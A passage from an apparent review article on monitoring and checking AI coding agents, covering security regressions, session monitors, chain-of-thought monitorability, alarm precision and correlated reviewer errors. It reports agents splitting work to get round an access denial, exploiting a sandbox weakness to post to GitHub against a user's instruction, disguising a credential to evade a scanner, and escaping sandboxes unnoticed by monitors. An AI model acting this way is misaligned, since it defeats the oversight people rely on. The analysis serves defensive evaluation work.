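Chen and colleagues found that latent degradation, their term for the loss of a protection without any scanner warning, became more common when they ran a static scanner after each round and rejected any revision that added a warning. It affected 12.5% of series without the scanner and 20.8% with it. A missing check, whether deleted or never written, may give the scanner no pattern to match.

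Before each revision, Chen and colleagues' own system lists the code's protections, such as functions that validate input and checks that a user's data must pass before it reaches a sensitive operation. It then rejects any revision that removes a protection without an equivalent replacement, fails the tests, adds a scanner warning or changes too many lines. With this system, latent degradation fell to 2.1%. They also report that the number of scanner warnings never rose from one round to the next, but the system guarantees this by rejecting every revision that raises it. They used another model's review, not an actual attack, to determine whether a protection had disappeared.

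Both studies had GPT-4o, an older model, revise code without a person or a full agent harness, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. Newer agents can still make their own code worse as they extend it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had 15 agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements grew. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few parts of the program. Human-written projects deteriorated less often and by less. The benchmark measured quality, not security, but convoluted code is harder to review, and Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities increased along with complexity.

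Fixing a flaw also doesn't stop an agent from introducing the same type of flaw later. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed three coding agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents repaired the flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new session, on another task where the same type of flaw was possible, they introduced it in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. Even with their memory features on, none of the agents recorded the lesson without being asked. All three used the same model, Qwen3.6, so agents using other models may do better.

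Giving the agents all 218 principles from a well-known secure coding set produced no measurable improvement, but restating the relevant principle for the kind of code they were writing reduced the rate to 16.7%. Guo and colleagues' system revises such principles after each failure and keeps only revisions that improve security in new trials. It reduced the rate to 11.5%. A flaw caught in one session is therefore a reason for a checker to look for the same flaw in later ones.

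### Reading the whole session

A monitor that reads an entire session and judges it once can consider all the evidence together, and it has fewer chances to be wrong. If its false positive rate were 0.4% per session instead of per step, it would flag one harmless session in 250 rather than more than half of them. In practice, the rate per session may well be higher, because a long session contains more that could look suspicious.

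OpenAI runs such a monitor on the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the March version, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor received the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their output. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it classified any suspicious behaviour by category and severity. People investigated the serious cases.

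In five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them, or fewer than one in 10,000, raised a moderate-severity alert, which is a manageable number for a security team. Many of those alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the monitor. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

These figures don't include a detection rate. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, so their reports would not include a well-hidden backdoor. The monitor also had a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test was easier than real use. OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

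One alert shows why it helps to review the whole session. An agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction and divided the work so that no single step looked clearly wrong. It eventually gave up on getting around the restriction and found a permitted method. OpenAI discovered that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour, and rewording them made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

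A review after the session is too late to stop a harmful command, but it can still keep harmful code from reaching users if someone acts before the next release. They may need to act fast, because developers merge some changes quickly and without review.

A newer OpenAI monitor works during the session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company built it after problems with an internal model that could work on one task for days. In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened the pull request. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so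 that the scanner wouldn't recognise it.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that watches each session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The first version of the monitor also interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

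Continuous monitoring requires more computation than a single review at the end. A monitor that rereads the whole record after each of 200 steps of equal length processes about 100 times as much text as one that reads it once, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

An attack can also continue past the end of a session. The xz attack lasted more than two years, and in the AISI incident of July 2026, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. A monitor that reads each session separately can miss an attack spread across sessions for the same reason that a hook can miss one spread across edits. BewAIre helps with this by checking earlier commits, but only after its filter has flagged the latest change.

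### How long will agents' reasoning be useful evidence?

OpenAI's monitors can read a model's written reasoning, which sometimes reveals its intent. Collin had no such evidence about Jia Tan. When the long-running model disguised the credential, it wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing so to get past the scanner. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability to read a model's intentions valuable but fragile, and urges developers to consider it when deciding how to build new models.

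Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on two limits to what models can do. A model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, because otherwise it could plan an attack without leaving a trace. It must also have trouble controlling what the reasoning contains. Both limits are weakening, according to tests that AISI published in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these changes are happening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

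AISI measured the first limit with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and the best earlier model in the tests solved ones that would take about six minutes.

The second limit still seemed to hold in March, when OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still had trouble doing so for tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test shows that they can do this but not how often they do.

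OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) examines why models become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's internal design had the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect this kind of monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with text prediction. If that link holds, the usual methods of improving models also erode the evidence that their written reasoning provides.

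A monitor can fall back on the agent's actions, but these are weaker evidence. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor examined only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model ran with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is consistent with pooling evidence, since a longer attack gives a monitor more actions to examine.

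Reasoning that reveals an attack will remain strong evidence whenever it appears, but innocent-looking reasoning will count for less, and a running score can reflect this. Suppose honest sessions always have innocent-looking reasoning. If only 10% of attacks have it too, it adds −2.3 to the score, enough to cancel nearly three of the suspicious changes in the earlier example. If half of attacks have it, it adds only −0.7, which doesn't cancel even one.

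## What do the published rates mean, and what does checking cost?

The chance that an alarm is a real attack depends on how rare attacks are as well as how accurate the check is. Most tests contain a far larger share of attacks than real work does, so their published rates are easy to misread.

### From error rates to alarms

Suppose that a share *r* of changes is malicious, and that a check has a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*. Out of *N* changes, the check catches *Nrd* malicious ones on average and wrongly flags *N*(1 − *r*)*f* harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

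precision = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Consider a company with 10,000 changes a week, about as many as Datadog has, and one malicious change among them. A check with 95% detection would catch 19 attacks in 20 weeks. The number of false alarms that come with them depends on *f*:

| False positive rate | False alarms per week | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3 | 24% |
| 0.4% | 40 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

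The top rate is Datadog's figure for BewAIre, and the bottom rate is roughly where its prototypes started. The middle rate is auto mode's and applies to single actions, so using it for whole changes is only an illustration.

When attacks are this rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. At a false positive rate of 0.03%, catching every attack instead of 95% of them would raise precision from 24% to 25%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 39%. For half the alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless change in 10,500. If the company had one attack a year instead of one a week, the 0.03% check would still raise 156 false alarms a year, and its precision would be 0.6%.

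A precision of 2.3% can still be useful. Someone who reads the 41 changes flagged each week has a 95% chance of seeing the attack, and nobody could read all 10,000 changes with the same care. If 10% of changes were flagged, there would be about 1,000 a week, which is also too many to read closely.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that search records of tool calls for signs of a hijacked or misbehaving agent. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases in test sets that mixed good and bad sessions, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. About half of their test sessions were attacks, so about 80% of the detector's alarms were correct. If 2% of sessions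 were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or one real alarm for every 12 false ones.

The choice of harmless sessions matters about as much. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. A false positive rate therefore means little without a description of the harmless sessions used to measure it.

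### How much a small test can show

Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode is based on nine misses among 52 real overeager actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% miss rate for the first stage alone is harder to interpret because it equals 3.4 of the 52 actions, which isn't a whole number. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. All 52 actions were either refused by an employee or flagged later, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

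Larger samples give narrower ranges. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, which gives a range of about 4.4% to 7.3%. Its false positive rate was 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls, which gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. These calculations treat every case as independent, but calls from the same session resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

A measured false positive rate of zero also has a margin of error. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* harmless cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*. A result of no false alarms therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. Doutre and colleagues report no false alarms in a test of 690 diffs, some of which were malicious. Even if all 690 had been harmless, the true rate could be as high as 0.43%. The company with 10,000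 changes a week could therefore average anywhere from zero to 43 false alarms a week.

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.03% would take about 10,000 harmless changes with no false alarms. A week or two of Datadog's real pull requests would be enough to estimate such a rate. The 0.03% that Lamb and colleagues report is credible if it comes from BewAIre's months of trial use rather than their much smaller test set, but they don't say whether it does.

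Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes cleared. BewAIre clears 99.97% of harmless changes and has a balanced accuracy of 93.5%, so (*d* + 99.97%) / 2 = 93.5%, which gives a detection rate *d* of about 87%. When attacks are rare, balanced accuracy is more informative than ordinary accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In the example, a check that approved everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 99.99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

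BewAIre's ordinary accuracy was 99.3%. If it missed 13% of attacks, and nearly all its errors were missed attacks, then about 5% of the test cases were attacks. A test of 500 changes would have included about 27 attacks, with three or four missed. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. BewAIre's perfect score on commits linked to npm compromises is hard to interpret because Lamb and colleagues don't give the number of commits. If there were ten, a check that catches only three attacks in four would have about a 6% chance of catching them all.

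These ranges account for chance in sampling the cases, but not for an unrepresentative set of cases. SecReason detected 323 of 324 cases, which gives a range of about 98.3% to 99.9%. But Han and colleagues found that such rules seldom catch flaws in tasks other than the ones they were written from.

### Two checks instead of one

A team that runs two checks can act on a change only when both flag it, or when either one does. Requiring both reduces false alarms but misses more malicious code, while acting on either one has the opposite effect.

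Auto mode requires both of its stages to flag an action. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions like those in Anthropic's set, the first stage would flag 934 and the second would confirm about 830 of them. The second stage therefore lowers detection from 93.4% to 83%, and even a better one could not catch the 66 that the first stage passed. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage would flag 850 and the second would confirm only 40. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would raise precision from 0.1% to 2%.

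The second stage can also reuse most of the first one's processing, because the text they receive differs only in the final instruction.

If either of two checks can raise the alarm, their miss rates multiply, provided the checks fail independently. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would then both miss only 1%. Their false positive rates roughly add, so two checks with false positive rates of 0.4% each would have a combined rate of up to 0.8%.

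Independence is a strong assumption, because some attacks are harder than others for every reviewer. Suppose that 80% of attacks are easy and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 42%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall. But both miss about 18% of the hard attacks, so they both miss about 3.6% of all attacks, rather than the 1% expected under independence, even though neither reviewer influences the other.

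In two tests, AI models missed the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In Yang and colleagues' test, three AI reviewers missed 14.3%, 10.9% and 9.2% of the same 1,088 planted flaws. All three missed 28 of the flaws, compared with about two to four if their errors had been independent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested four AI models on synthetic images instead of code, found a larger overlap. The models caught 44% of the fakes on average, and all four missed 38.8%, compared with 9.9% if their errors had been independent.

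AI models from different companies may share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train models on overlapping public text, sometimes build them from the same base models, and evaluate them on the same tests. Using reviewers from two companies is therefore weak evidence that their blind spots differ, and the paper recommends measuring the overlap again whenever a model changes.

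*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as capability rose, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

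These results apply only indirectly to code review. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models made the same mistake when both were wrong. A reviewer that can only approve or reject code can miss an attack only by approving it, so two reviewers that both miss an attack always make the same mistake. A team therefore needs to know how often both reviewers miss the same attack. A more directly relevant finding is that a model grading another model tends to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A model that reviews code written by a model from its own family could fail in the same way.

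*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large study of programming, though it concerns writing code. Twelve models solved 224 problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. Taking a majority vote among five solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the solutions came from a single model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so giving one model several reviewing roles may help less than adding a different model.

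The stronger models in this study failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict the two earlier studies. The three studies used different tasks, models and measures, and most of the twelve models are now old, so it is unclear whether today's best reviewers are becoming more alike.

Combining agents' work can still help when their errors partly overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model found 15 issues in about 600 lines of code it had written, and a different model found six, with only four in common. But two reviewers can also differ because one of them is wrong, and according to the study, low overlap doesn't show that the extra findings are correct.

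Checks that use different evidence are less likely to fail together. In auto mode, a prompt injection that gets past the probe can't directly influence the classifier, because the classifier never receives it. Anthropic gives no combined detection rate for the two. A package lookup such as YUL's differs even more from a model's judgement, since it fails on file layouts it can't parse rather than on code that looks plausible. A human reviewer may also catch problems that another model would miss. In the image study, people's pattern of errors was very different from those of the four models, which were very similar to one another.

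### What the checks cost

The table compares costs from the first generated word to the end of a session. "Missing" means that the developers haven't published a figure.

| Check | Money | Delay | Interruptions | Human time per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecReason, during writing | 10–60% more tokens; price missing | Scanning adds 0.9% on average | About one warning to the model per attempt, on tasks prone to flaws | No person involved |
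| YUL, before an edit | Missing | Missing | A blocked write and a retry; false alarm rate missing | No person involved |
| Auto mode, before an action | Missing | Missing | Blocks 0.4% of harmless actions; usually one retry each | Missing |
| Auto-review, before an action leaves the sandbox | Missing | Missing | Stops to ask the user 3 times in 10,000 actions | Missing |
| BewAIre, on pull requests | Missing | Missing | About 3 false alarms in 10,000 changes, sent to security staff | Missing |
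| OpenAI's code reviewer | Missing | Missing | Comments on 36% of pull requests written by Codex | Missing |
| Cloudflare's reviewers | $0.98 (median) | 3 min 39 s (median) | Engineers override 0.6% of changes | Missing |
| BewAIre, on packages | $0.025 (median size), estimated | Under 5 minutes in one case | Missing | Missing |
| OpenAI's monitor, after a session | Missing | Up to 30 minutes | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months | Missing |

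The last column is nearly empty, although human time may well be the largest cost. OpenAI's formula for when a reviewer should comment includes the effort of checking a comment, but Trębacz and colleagues publish no value for it. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, the false alarms at the three rates in the first example would take 45 minutes, 10 hours and 250 hours a week. 250 hours is full-time work for about six people. At Cloudflare's median price, automated reviews of all 10,000 changes would cost about $10,000, so at a 10% false positive rate the staff could easily cost more than the reviews.

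*One Detector Fits All* (2025) comes closest to measuring how much human time checking takes. A multinational software company used the study's detector of malicious Python packages on 584 of its dependencies. Over 37 days, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day. By the study's estimate, a security engineer would need a few minutes a day to review them.

No attack occurred during the trial, so every error was a false alarm, and the reported accuracy of 97.12% implies a false positive rate of about 2.9%. The 10% rate given in the study came from an earlier dataset at the same setting. The workload was light because the company had few new package versions to check. At 2.9%, checking 10,000 pull requests a week would produce nearly 300 false alarms.

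When a model deals with the alarm, it uses extra computation, and the amount depends on when the alarm arrives. In Han and colleagues' test with deliberately bad rules, repairing the finished answer used 2.8 to 4.4 times as many tokens as normal, while SecReason used 0.9 to 1.6 times as many. YUL's developers don't report a false alarm rate, but the hook would raise an alarm whenever an agent chose an older version on purpose, for instance because the newest one needs a later version of the programming language.

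Datadog avoids scanning identical packages twice by storing BewAIre's verdict on each package under a fingerprint of its contents. When a package is upgraded, BewAIre can skip the unchanged code. Very large diffs are still slow to scan because BewAIre processes them in many pieces, and Lamb and colleagues had to set long time limits and cap the number of pieces.

### Why the results don't form a ranking

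The detection rates below look comparable, but the developers tested their systems on very different cases.

| Result | Cases behind it |
|---|---|
| SecReason, 99.7% | Accidental flaws that models wrote in test tasks |
| Auto mode, 83% | Real overeager actions by Anthropic's agents |
| Auto mode, 94.3% | Synthetic data exfiltration |
| Auto-review, 90.3% | Synthetic overeager actions |
| Auto-review, 99.3% | Synthetic prompt injections |
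| BewAIre on pull requests, about 87% | Past attacks mixed with attacks written for the test |
| BewAIre on packages, 95.5% | Past malware |

Synthetic attacks are plentiful, and testers know which samples are malicious, but they include only what their writers thought of. Trębacz and colleagues used them because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic to test on. Past malware is real, but collections of it contain only attacks that somebody caught, and a model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Accidental flaws show whether a check can find dangerous code that nobody has tried to disguise.

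Real traffic is the best source of false positive rates, because nearly all of it is harmless. Auto mode's 0.4% and the 0.9% of user-approved requests that Auto-review refused both come from real traffic. Real traffic is a poor source of detection rates, because nobody knows what the check missed. Published rates also use different units, such as actions, programs, pull requests or packages.

Abbasi and colleagues show how much the choice of test can change a result. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs. A detector that read the full text of each session had an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo (guessing would score 0.5). The same kind of detector scored 0.996 on AgentDojo when it was trained on that collection. Each detector had probably learned how its training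 collection was made. In AgentDrift, for example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones.

AlignmentCheck, a prompt that Meta released for judging agents' actions, needed no training on either collection and did better, but its results also depended on the test. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, its AUC on AgentDojo was above 0.93. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 32% of the sessions it flagged on AgentDojo would be real attacks, compared with 5.4% on AgentDrift.

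Even the ranking of two detectors can change when an agent uses unfamiliar tools. On AgentDrift, a model that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUC of 0.936, against 0.879 for a simpler statistical model. Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of some tools to simulate tools the detectors had never encountered. The sequence model lost its lead by the time about half of the calls were to these tools, and with every name hidden, its AUC was 0.674, against 0.787 for the simpler model.
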